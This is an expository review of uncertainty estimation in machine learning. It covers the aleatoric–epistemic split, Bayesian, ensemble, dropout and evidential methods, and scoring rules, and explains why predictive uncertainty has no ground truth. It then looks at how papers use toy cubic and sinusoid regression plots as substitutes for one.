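# Comparing uncertainty estimation methods without ground truth: toy regression plots and out-of-distribution detection benchmarks

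## What an uncertainty estimate is and how models produce one

In machine learning, uncertainty quantification means attaching to each prediction an estimate of how wrong it might be. A neural network that forecasts tomorrow's temperature can output 18 degrees or, more usefully, 18 degrees give or take 2. Researchers have proposed many ways of estimating this margin, but the methods are hard to compare because no data set records how uncertain a model should have been. Researchers have therefore argued for their methods largely with two substitutes: plots of error bands around a curve fitted to a few points, and benchmarks that test whether uncertainty rises on inputs from a data set other than the one used for training.

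### One prediction, two kinds of uncertainty

The basic object is the predictive distribution p(y | x), the probabilities a model gives to the possible outputs y for one input x. In classification, where the output is a category, the distribution is a list of probabilities, such as 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox when the input is a photo. In regression, where the output is a number, the distribution is usually a Gaussian, a bell curve whose mean μ is the best guess and whose variance σ² sets the width.

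A predictive distribution can be wide for two different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome itself and more training data would not remove it. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and more data, such as a dictionary entry, could reduce it. Some authors call these "data uncertainty" and "model uncertainty", as Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) do in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*.

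The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on which features the model sees, though. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two classes overlap when a learner sees only one feature, and no number of extra examples will separate them in the overlap. With a second feature, the classes no longer overlap, but a model with more inputs needs more data to fit. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split of entropy into the two kinds "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data".

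The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may not matter if someone has to act on the prediction immediately, as Bayesians have often argued. It starts to matter when it is possible to wait, hand the case to a person or collect more examples, because more examples reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

### Prior, posterior and the average over models

A predictive distribution alone does not show which kind of uncertainty made it wide. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin that lands heads with probability α. If every value of α is equally likely, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2. It is also 1/2 if the coin is known to be fair. The prediction is the same whether we know nothing about α or know it exactly, so to tell the two cases apart we have to look at how belief is spread over the candidate models, here the possible values of α.

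Bayesian statistics supplies that higher level. It starts from a prior, p(h), which gives each candidate model h a plausibility before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability that the model gave to the data D, and rescales:

p(h | D) ∝ p(h) · p(D | h)

The result is the posterior. Suppose all values of α start out equally plausible. After 7 heads in 10 tosses the posterior peaks at 0.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.13, and after 700 heads in 1,000 it still peaks at 0.7, but the standard deviation has shrunk to about 0.014. The remaining width is epistemic uncertainty. (It covers only the candidates on the list. If the truth is not among them, the posterior can become very narrow around a wrong answer.)

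For a neural network, each candidate model is one setting w of all the weights, and the prediction is an average over settings, weighted by the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This is Bayesian model averaging. For a modern network, the integral is over millions of dimensions and has no closed form, which is why there are so many methods for approximating it.

### Splitting the total

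When a method produces several predictive distributions for the same input, two formulas divide the total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) derives both.

For numerical outputs the formula is the law of total variance. With M models, where model m predicts mean μₘ and variance σₘ², and μ̄ is the average of the means:

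total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The first term, the mean of the variances, is the average noise the models predict, and it counts as aleatoric. The second, the variance of the means, measures how much the models' mean predictions differ, and it counts as epistemic. If three networks predict means of 1, 2 and 3, each with variance 1, the aleatoric part is the mean variance, 1. The average prediction is 2 and the squared deviations from it are 1, 0 and 1, so the epistemic part is their mean, 0.67. The total is 1.67. If all three networks had predicted a mean of 2, the epistemic part would have been zero.

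Some software divides by M − 1 instead of M when computing the variance across networks. With three networks, that would change the 0.67 to 1. Error bands in published plots usually show standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances. Here they are 1, 0.82 and 1.29, and the first two do not sum to the third.

Variance makes no sense for unordered labels, since there is no distance between "cat" and "fox". Classification uses entropy instead, H(p) = −Σ p log p, which is 0 bits when one class is certain and 1 bit when two classes have even odds. The decomposition has the same form:

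entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

The average entropy is the aleatoric part. Mutual information, the epistemic part, is how much uncertainty about the label would drop if we knew which model was right. If two networks both give cat and dog even odds, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, the average entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. If instead one network is certain of cat and the other is certain of dog, the average prediction is still fifty-fifty, so the total is still 1 bit. But each network's entropy is now zero, so the whole bit is epistemic.

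Both formulas are open to dispute. The variance formula uses only the mean and variance of each model's prediction. If one model predicts a single broad peak and another predicts two separate peaks with the same mean and variance, the epistemic term is zero even though the models disagree. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that mutual information detects such differences.

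*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats an objection from Wimmer and colleagues (2023) that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. For the coin, mutual information is about 0.28 bits if every α is equally likely, but a full bit if the coin is known to be either double-headed or double-tailed, even though we know far more about the coin in the second case. A defender could reply that a single toss would then reveal which kind of coin it is. Depeweg and colleagues show that mutual information also equals the expected information that one new label would provide about the weights, and the full bit is correct under that interpretation. Mutual information is therefore better at measuring how informative the next label would be than at measuring ignorance in general.

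### How the methods arrive at an uncertainty

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior itself. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion over a surface that is lower where weights are more probable, and proposes the end point as the next sample. An accept-or-reject step corrects for errors in the simulation. If the chain runs long enough, the samples follow the true posterior, and the spread of their predictions gives the epistemic uncertainty. This takes an enormous amount of computation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) spreads the work over 512 specialised processors and reports that one sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. The paper offers HMC as a standard for checking methods that need less computation, not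 as a method for practical use.

A Gaussian process (GP) puts the prior directly on functions rather than on weights. The user picks a covariance function, which sets how closely the outputs at two inputs should agree, usually according to the distance between them. For regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior can then be computed exactly with matrix algebra. With common covariance functions, its variance is small near the training inputs and returns to the prior variance far from them. Once the covariance function and noise level are fixed, this variance depends only on where the training inputs lie, not on the outputs observed there. As Gal and Ghahramani (2015) recall in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, a neural network with one hidden layer and random weights becomes a GP as the layer becomes infinitely wide.

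Mean-field variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) gives each weight its own Gaussian, so training learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of a single value. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between this approximation and the posterior. In practice, the loss has one term for fitting the data and one for staying close to the prior. At prediction time, the user draws several sets of weights and looks at how much the outputs vary. Because the Gaussians are independent, the method cannot represent a posterior in which one weight may be large only when another is small.

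Dropout was originally a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. The same input is run through the network many times with different units off, and the average output is the prediction. The uncertainty is the variance across the runs plus a constant for noise. They derive this as a form of variational inference. The method works on any network already trained with dropout and needs no extra training. In their regression formula, the noise constant depends on the dropout probability, the weight decay, the size of the data set and an assumed length scale. It is the same for every input, so any difference in uncertainty between inputs comes from the random switching. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the dropout rate sets both the strength of regularisation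 and the size of the uncertainty.

Deep ensembles don't require a posterior. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) presents them as an alternative to Bayesian methods. The method trains several networks (five by default) on the full data set from different random starting weights and averages their predictive distributions. Each network outputs a mean and a variance, like the three in the worked example. Even so, Izmailov and colleagues later found that ensemble predictions were closer to HMC's than those of standard variational inference were, though they still differed from HMC's. Gillis and Trappenberg repeat the usual explanation that separately trained networks settle in different valleys of the loss surface, whereas mean-field inference and dropout explore the area around a single valley and so tend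 to understate epistemic uncertainty.

An evidential model produces both its prediction and its uncertainty estimate in one pass through one network. For classification, it outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. With three classes, the parameters (1, 1, 1) make every list equally likely, while (100, 100, 100) concentrate nearly all the probability on lists close to one third for each class. The average prediction is the same in both cases. The sum of the parameters, 3 in the first case and 300 in the second, represents the amount of evidence, and a low sum means high epistemic uncertainty. Because there are no other networks to compare predictions with, the spread of the distribution depends entirely on the training loss. Gillis and Trappenberg list sensitivity to the regulariser, one term of that loss, as a known weakness.

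### Calibration and proper scoring rules

We can check some properties of a predictive distribution against outcomes. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match long-run frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. In regression, about 95% of outcomes should fall inside the 95% intervals. However, a well-calibrated model can still be of little use. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

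A scoring rule catches that forecaster, because it grades each forecast against what then happened. The rule is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The standard example is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(y | x), where lower is better. Say the true chance of rain is 0.7. Using natural logarithms, a report of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.61, a timid 0.5 scores 0.69 and a bold 0.9 scores 0.76. For a Gaussian prediction the score is, up to a constant,

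½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

which punishes a band for being too narrow and for being too wide. If the prediction misses by 2, a variance of 1 costs 2.0, a variance of 4 costs 1.19 and a variance of 100 costs 2.32. Many networks already train on a proper scoring rule, since the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is the negative log-likelihood under another name, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues observe.

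Suppose two methods make predictions for the same input. The ensemble from the worked example gives a mean of 2, with an aleatoric variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 0.67. A dropout network also gives a mean of 2, but with variances of 1.57 and 0.10. Treated as Gaussians, the two predictions are identical and get the same score whatever the outcome, even though the ensemble's estimate implies that more data would help a good deal and the dropout network's implies that it would hardly help. Testing both methods on a practical task can show which is better for that task, but the result may not hold for another. *probly* (Hofman, Damke et al., 2026) tested many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. A single network was hard to beat at choosing which predictions to withhold, but a deep ensemble clearly beat it at detecting images from outside the collection. Such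 tests leave open which of the two uncertainty estimates at that input is better, and what we would have to observe to find out.

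## Why there is no ground truth for predictive uncertainty

To check whether a model's predicted uncertainty at an input is correct, we would need to know the true distribution of labels at that input and the epistemic uncertainty that a learner with the same training data ought to have. An ordinary data set contains neither. The true distribution exists, but we see only one draw from it. The correct epistemic uncertainty depends on the learner as well as on the world, so no amount of observation alone would reveal it.

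### Two missing targets

Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict from a patient's records whether the patient will return within a month. For records x, the probability of return is θ(x), which we could measure if thousands of patients had exactly these records. In practice only one patient has them, and that patient either returned or did not. A single return is compatible with every value of θ(x) above zero.

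Models can still estimate θ(x), because patients with similar records presumably have similar probabilities. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) calls this a regularity assumption. A decision tree makes it explicitly by treating the probability as constant within each region, so the labels in a region are like repeated tosses of the same coin. If the assumption fails at x, we cannot detect this from the single label observed there.

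Epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth at all. Bengs and colleagues tabulate three levels: the label, the distribution over labels, and the distribution over those distributions, which expresses a learner's belief. Their table lists a ground truth for the label and the label distribution, but none for the belief.

Predictive uncertainty has no single correct value because it depends on the prior as well as the data. For the coin that landed heads 7 times in 10, a prior that treats all biases as equally plausible gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.13. A statistician who knows that most coins are close to fair, and gives that knowledge the weight of 100 earlier tosses split evenly, gets 0.05. Both calculations apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same tosses. A richer class of models has much the same effect as a vaguer prior, because more candidates fit the data.

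We can call one of the two numbers correct only if we assume something more, for example that someone drew the coin at random from a bag whose mix of biases we know. Researchers who use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a substitute for ground truth make this kind of assumption when they fix the network and the prior in advance.

### What one label per input can test

One label per input is still enough to compare predictive distributions on average. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, build on a classical result about proper scoring rules, which for the negative log-likelihood reads:

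expected score = H(θ) + KL(θ ‖ prediction)

Here H(θ) is the entropy of the true label distribution, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from it. The test score estimates their sum, which isn't enough to judge how good a forecast was. If the true probability is 0.8 everywhere, a perfect forecaster scores 0.50 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms; 1 bit is 0.69 nats). On labels with no randomness, a mediocre forecaster who gives the right answer a probability of 0.61 scores about the same. But H(θ) does not depend on the method, so the difference between two methods' scores on the same test set estimates how much closer one of them is to the true distribution on average.

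Single labels can also be used to test how an uncertainty score ranks inputs. Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2025), in *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*, studied a common metric, the probability that a misclassified input has a higher uncertainty score than a correctly classified one. They proved for binary classification that a score maximises this metric exactly when it orders the inputs by their true probability of misclassification, even though nobody observes those probabilities. The result holds for test inputs from the same distribution as the training data. It covers both kinds of uncertainty together, because either label noise or a fault in the model can cause a misclassification.

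### Two predictors with the same score

A score on single labels does not depend on how a method divides its uncertainty, as the ensemble and the dropout network with identical predictions showed. In a sharper example, two predictors estimate the probability that a yes-or-no label is yes. Predictor A puts all its weight on 0.5, while predictor B splits its weight equally between 0.01 and 0.99. Both average to 0.5, so they get the same score.

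| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of "yes" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score on a "yes" or a "no" (nats) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty (nats) | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Epistemic uncertainty (nats) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Probability that two labels for the input agree | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The total entropy of B's average prediction is 0.69 nats. Each of its two candidates has an entropy of 0.06, and the remaining 0.64 is mutual information. Testing A and B on a million more inputs with one label each would not distinguish them if their average probabilities also matched at those inputs, because they would score the same on every one.

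Two labels for the same input do distinguish A from B. Under A, the labels are independent coin flips and agree half the time, while under B they agree with probability 0.01² + 0.99², or 0.98. If we score each joint prediction by its negative log probability, A always gets 1.39 nats, while B gets 0.71 when the labels agree and 4.62 when they differ. Tests with repeated human labels and joint predictions use this difference. They check whether B's joint prediction fits the labels, but they don't show that a learner with B's training data should have had 0.64 nats of epistemic uncertainty.

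### Why no loss function singles out the honest report

Evidential models made the problem pressing because they learn to output a distribution Q over values of θ from single labels. Their loss L₂(Q, y) must therefore compare a distribution with one observed label. Bengs and colleagues asked whether such a loss can lead to faithful epistemic uncertainty.

Their 2022 paper considers repeated tosses of one coin and sets two requirements for the Q that minimises the loss. First, the uncertainty of Q should never increase on average as tosses accumulate, and should decrease at some point. Second, Q should converge to a point mass on the true θ as the number of tosses approaches infinity.

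The simplest candidate averages an ordinary loss, such as cross-entropy, over Q. This fails because cross-entropy is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the loss of the average prediction is never higher than the average loss. Suppose Q is split equally between 0.6 and 0.8. The average loss is 0.367 for heads and 1.263 for tails. If Q is instead a point mass at 0.7, the loss is 0.357 for heads and 1.204 for tails, which is lower in both cases. The minimiser is therefore always a point mass on the observed frequency. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, it expresses complete certainty that θ is 0.7, and after a single toss of heads, it expresses complete certainty that the coin can never land tails.

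Developers counter this with a penalty, λ times the divergence of Q from a uniform distribution. Two further theorems of Bengs and colleagues say that too small a λ breaks the requirement that uncertainty shrink with more tosses, and that too large a λ prevents convergence to the truth. The reason is easiest to see in the general solution of the penalised problem:

Q(θ) ∝ exp(−average loss at θ / λ)

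With cross-entropy, this is the posterior that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have after 1/λ tosses, regardless of the actual number of tosses. For λ = 0.1, the result after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses is the same as after 7 in 10, with a standard deviation of 0.13 where Bayes' rule gives 0.014. For λ = 0.00001, ten tosses produce the confidence appropriate to 100,000. The formula also shows that no fixed λ works for cross-entropy, because the width does not shrink to zero as the number of tosses grows. The two theorems alone leave open the possibility that some λ between "too small" and "too large" would work.

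Setting λ to one divided by the number of tosses would recover the Bayesian posterior. But then, as Bengs and colleagues object, the uncertainty comes from whoever sets λ. They ran a simulation with the Brier score, which uses squared differences between probabilities and labels. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the entropy of Q was 4.9 bits with λ = 0.1 and 8.2 bits with λ = 10, on a scale from 0 for a point mass to 9.97 for the uniform distribution. (The entropy did fall with more tosses, as it would if the penalty applied once to the whole sample and not once per toss.)

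These theorems cover particular losses. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for a result about losses in general. They extended the idea of a proper scoring rule one level up. A forecaster believes Q and reports Q̂, and the expected loss is

S(Q̂, Q) = E over θ from Q of [ E over y from θ of L₂(Q̂, y) ]

A rule is proper if the honest report Q̂ = Q is always among the best, and strictly proper if it is always the only best one. Predictors A and B show that no rule can be strictly proper. The forecaster is scored on one label, so averaging the loss over Q and then over labels is the same as averaging it over labels drawn from the mean of Q. The beliefs of A and B have the same mean, so forecasters who hold them expect the same loss from every report. Any report that is best for one forecaster is also best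 for the other, so their different honest reports cannot each be the only best one.

The theorems in the 2023 paper address rules that are merely proper, and rule out two families of losses. For two classes, one family consists of losses under which some report beats another whichever label occurs, so a forecaster should never give the losing report, even if it is honest. This family includes losses that penalize concentration; under them, a forecaster who knows θ exactly does better by reporting a slightly wider distribution. The paper shows that the loss used in deep evidential regression, an early evidential model for numerical outputs, meets the corresponding condition for regression.

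The other family contains losses that depend continuously on the report and rank reports by the average probability they assign to the observed label. The theorem is too strong as stated for this family, because with two classes the Brier score of the average prediction meets its conditions, yet an honest report minimises it. That loss is still unsuitable, because it does not depend on the spread of Q.

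This argument applies to losses that compare a distribution over distributions with a single label, whether the loss is a training objective or a test score. No benchmark can therefore identify the honest Q by averaging such a score over single labels. The argument doesn't apply to Bayesian inference, where the prior supplies information that the loss can't, or to deep ensembles, whose members each train on an ordinary scoring rule. That doesn't make either method correct.

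Learning Q from frequencies would require a sample of different values of θ for the same input. No such sample can exist, because θ is constant at a given input. Thousands of patients with identical records would reveal one probability and no spread. Bengs and colleagues conclude from this that learning Q has to be Bayesian and has to depend on a prior.

### Away from the training data

For inputs unlike the training data, even the true label distribution may not exist. The joint distribution of inputs and labels determines the conditional probability θ(x) only for inputs that distribution can produce. For example, a network trained on handwritten digits has no correct probability of "seven" to assign to a picture of a shoe.

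In other cases the labels exist, but the training data contain no information about them. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a minimal example with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All training examples are at input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At input 1, every label equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a million training examples, both values of the bit are still equally likely, but a single label observed at input 1 would reveal it.

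A regression curve may well continue smoothly past the last training point, and someone can measure it there. But how fast the error band should widen before anyone has measured depends on what we assume about the curve. High uncertainty seems sensible for the shoe, but no label can show whether it should be 1 nat or 2.

### The substitutes

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wrote in their paper on deep ensembles that evaluation is hard because "the 'ground truth' uncertainty estimates are usually not available". They chose two measures with practical uses in mind. The first was calibration, which they assessed with proper scoring rules. The second was whether a network trained on one data set becomes more uncertain on a completely different one. They reasoned that it should, because such inputs lie far from the training data. They also drew error bands for 20 points scattered around a cubic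 curve, as a qualitative check.

Ground truth for the label distribution is usually not available, though repeated labels could reveal it. Epistemic uncertainty has no true value to compare against until someone has fixed a model class and a prior. Scoring rules test the predictive distribution as a whole, so two models with the same predictive distribution would score the same even if their epistemic uncertainty differed. Testing on an out-of-distribution data set does provide evidence about epistemic uncertainty, but only by assuming that uncertainty should be higher there, and that assumption doesn't specify how much higher.

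Language models also lack a ground truth for uncertainty. *Position* (2026), a critique of uncertainty methods for these models, reports that researchers usually check whether uncertain answers are more often wrong. For free text, they first have to define "wrong". Some require a minimum word overlap with a reference answer, and others use a second model to judge the answer. The paper reports that flaws in these judgements make the ranking of methods unstable.

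### The dispute over the definitions

Some researchers object to the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty itself, not just the formulas for computing it. Their favourite example is a coin that is either double-headed or double-tailed, and predictor B is a softened version of it. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* gives three incompatible answers from the literature for how much epistemic uncertainty there is in the coin example. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining models, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of models still in play, it is close to zero. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on how many examples lie nearby.

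Aleatoric uncertainty also lacks a ground truth, because which error counts as irreducible depends on the choice of model. A straight line fitted to data from a curve leaves some error no matter how many points are added, but a different model could reduce that error.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the two words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are too few. They report that researchers have used "aleatoric" for the entropy of the training data, the entropy of the evaluation data, the average entropy of the current models' predictions, and the entropy that would remain after infinite data, all of which can differ. Mutual information computed from finite data is only an estimate of how much uncertainty infinite data would remove, and it may be a very poor one. They instead define uncertainty as the loss a person expects after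 choosing the best action under current beliefs. With this definition, squared error gives variance and log loss gives entropy.

Young turns the two-input example into a theorem. At input 1, all the uncertainty is epistemic when measured by mutual information, yet no amount of additional training data reduces it. Epistemic uncertainty therefore cannot be defined both as mutual information and as the uncertainty that more training data would remove. Young accepts that "reducible" could instead mean reducible by some data from somewhere, but points out that reducibility then depends on which data one is able to collect. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, finds a related problem. When a network has more weights than it needs, different weight settings can produce the same function, and uncertainty about the weights can persist even as data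 accumulate.

Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also often highly correlated in practice. The ICLR review cites an experiment by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods tested, and *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) lists several later studies with similar findings. Such correlations suggest that both estimates measure the same thing, but they do not prove it. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the true quantities may be correlated too, for instance if a model makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous inputs. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also reports a model, designed to separate the two, in which epistemic uncertainty followed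 prediction errors and aleatoric uncertainty did not.

Defenders of the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty mostly concede that it depends on the choice of model or input features. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) calls the distinction unambiguous only within a chosen model, since a coin toss stops being random for someone who knows the coin's full physical state. *JUCAL* (2026) stresses that the definitions share the idea that aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain for someone who knew p(y | x) perfectly. Adding a feature changes x, so it can also change how much of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

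Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier keep the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but choose the formulas to suit the task's loss function. If two equally likely models give "yes" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.06 nats under log-loss. Under zero-one loss, which counts only wrong answers, it is zero, because both models would answer "yes".

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, also accept the distinction but criticise the estimates. A network that predicts both a mean and a variance fits the variance to its own errors. If the noise variance is 1 and the predicted mean is off by 2, the learned variance tends towards 5 (1 + 2²), so the systematic error is counted as noise. In their test problem, a deep ensemble did this in a region where the data had almost no noise but the curve was hard to learn. The networks all made similar mistakes there,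 so the epistemic estimate stayed low.

Calling an estimate wrong in this way requires a definition of the right value. Paplhám and colleagues use regret, the extra expected loss of a prediction compared with the best possible prediction at that input. Both A and B predict 0.5. If the true probability is 0.5, the regret is zero and A's epistemic estimate is exactly right. If the true probability is 0.99, the regret is 0.64 nats and B's estimate is exactly right. Under this definition, epistemic uncertainty has a correct value that depends on the true probability, but single labels do not reveal it.

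Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, object that regret can be zero by luck. Someone with no data who guesses that a coin has a 0.5 probability of heads has no regret if the coin happens to be fair, but should still be very unsure. They therefore average the regret over all the truths that remain plausible given the data, weighted by a reference posterior that does not depend on the method under test. For squared error, this average equals the variance of the reference posterior plus the squared distance between the prediction and the posterior's mean. If that posterior has mean 2 and variance 0.67, and every network in an ensemble predicts 3, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero, but the target is 0.67 + (3 − 2)² = 1.67.

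This definition accounts for bad luck, good luck and bias, and it comes closer than the other proposals here to a ground truth for what a learner should report. It requires knowing how plausible each possible truth was before seeing the data. Wizgall and colleagues knew this because they kept the inputs of real data sets and generated the labels themselves.

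## Toy regression plots judged by eye

A toy regression plot shows a method's mean prediction and error band on a data set with one input and one output, usually alongside the true curve. Readers look for a band that is narrow where there are training points and wider where there are none. These plots are appealing because they show the whole problem at once, which is impossible with photos or patient records. However, they don't show how wide the band should be, so readers have to judge that themselves.

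### Making the plot

Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Teaching Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning through Use Cases*, sets the plot as a student exercise. The training data are sin(x) plus Gaussian noise, with inputs from −π to π. The noise's standard deviation grows from about 0.006 at the left end to 0.14 at the right. Students fit an ensemble of five networks that each output a mean and a variance. They then run the ensemble on inputs from −2π to 2π, well past the data on both sides, and plot the mean as a line with an uncertainty band around it.

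The width of the band depends on what the researcher chooses to draw. The three networks in the earlier example had an average prediction of 2 and a total standard deviation of 1.29. A band of ±2 standard deviations runs from −0.58 to 4.58, and a band of ±3 runs from −1.87 to 5.87. If we draw only the epistemic part at ±2, the band runs from 0.37 to 3.63. The same estimate can therefore appear as a band 3.3 units wide or 7.7 units wide.

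Students should find that the standard deviation is larger outside the training interval than inside. They can also plot the true sine curve to confirm that the predictions there are badly wrong. Valdenegro-Toro also expects uncertainty to grow in proportion to the distance from the edge of the data.

### The cubic data set

Many papers use the same toy regression problem. In *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015) drew 20 inputs at random from [−4, 4] and set y = x³ plus Gaussian noise of variance 9. They used this data to test probabilistic backpropagation, which gives each weight its own Gaussian and updates the means and variances directly during training. They fitted a network with 100 hidden units and plotted its predictions with a band of ±3 standard deviations, next to the results of variational inference,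 ordinary backpropagation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC).

The HMC panel, based on 30,000 samples, was the reference for judging the other panels. Hernández-Lobato and Adams called it the ground truth, although it is correct only for the network and prior they had chosen. They concluded that probabilistic and ordinary backpropagation came much closer to it than variational inference did, but gave no numerical measure of closeness. Ordinary backpropagation produces a single setting of the weights and so represents no epistemic uncertainty. Its resemblance to HMC must therefore lie mostly in the mean curve, which is not what an uncertainty plot is meant to compare.

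Lakshminarayanan and colleagues kept the data and the network but left out HMC. Their four panels add one ingredient at a time:

- five networks trained on squared error, with the variance of their predictions as the band
- one network that learns its own variance with a proper scoring rule
- the same network with adversarial training, which adds slightly altered inputs chosen to raise the loss
- an ensemble of five such networks

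They wrote that the results "clearly demonstrate" two things: learning the variance improves the uncertainty estimate, and so does combining networks, especially far from the data. Without a reference panel, "improves" can only mean that the band looks more like what the reader expects. The first and last panels also don't show the same quantity. The networks trained on squared error have no noise estimate, so their band contains only disagreement, while the band of the final ensemble contains disagreement plus learned noise. It would be wider even if the networks disagreed equally in both cases. (The paper had other evidence, including likelihood scores on ten real data sets.)

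The cubic is so steep that the noise barely affects how the plot looks. Many versions of the plot run from x = −6 to x = 6, and the curve climbs from −216 to 216 over that range. A noise band of ±3 standard deviations is 18 units wide, or about 4% of that climb, so nearly everything a reader notices is extrapolation.

Later papers changed the problem. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) kept the training interval but wrote the noise as N(0, 3), which conventionally means a variance of 3, or a standard deviation of 1.73. *n-MeRCI* (Moukari, Simon and colleagues, 2019) shifted three of the 20 points to act as outliers and magnified the spread tenfold to make it visible. *Bayesian Predictive Coding* (2025) left a gap in the middle of the data. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) confined the noise to the central part of the interval,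 where it becomes larger than the curve itself.

| Version | Training inputs | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Hernández-Lobato and Adams | 20 points in [−4, 4] | standard deviation 3 |
| Lakshminarayanan and colleagues | 20 points in [−4, 4] | standard deviation 3 |
| *Deep Evidential Regression* | [−4, 4] | written N(0, 3) |
| Moukari and colleagues | 20 points in [−4, 4], three of them outliers | standard deviation 3 |
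| *Bayesian Predictive Coding* | half in [−5, −3], half in [3, 5] | standard deviation 3 |
| Choi and colleagues | [−4, 4] | standard deviation rising from 0 at x = −2 to 20 at x = 2, none elsewhere |

None of these changes is unreasonable, but they mean that plots from different papers can't be compared directly. To compare two methods, someone has to rerun both on the same points. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library for uncertainty methods, also uses the problem for teaching, in a tutorial on evidential regression where users fit y = x³.

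### Sinusoids and gaps

The original cubic data test extrapolation under constant noise. Papers tend to use a sine wave to test whether a method can learn noise that varies with the input. *CUPID* (2026), which adds uncertainty estimates to an already trained network, uses a sinusoid between x = 5 and x = 14 with less noise in the middle than at the ends. *Bayesian Predictive Coding* plots the two kinds of uncertainty separately, using a wave with varying noise for aleatoric uncertainty and the cubic with a gap in the data for epistemic uncertainty.

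A gap between two clusters of training points is a harder test than the outer edges, because the network has data on both sides and could interpolate between them with high confidence. For some approximations, the uncertainty band provably cannot widen enough in the gap. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) recommends a cubic with a gap, which it credits to Ober and Rasmussen (2019). The gap is wide enough that a good method shows more uncertainty there, but narrow enough that poor methods do not. The paper warns that this plot gives a limited view. All the models it compared had roughly constant uncertainty wherever there were data, so the plot could not show whether the band would widen where points are sparse.

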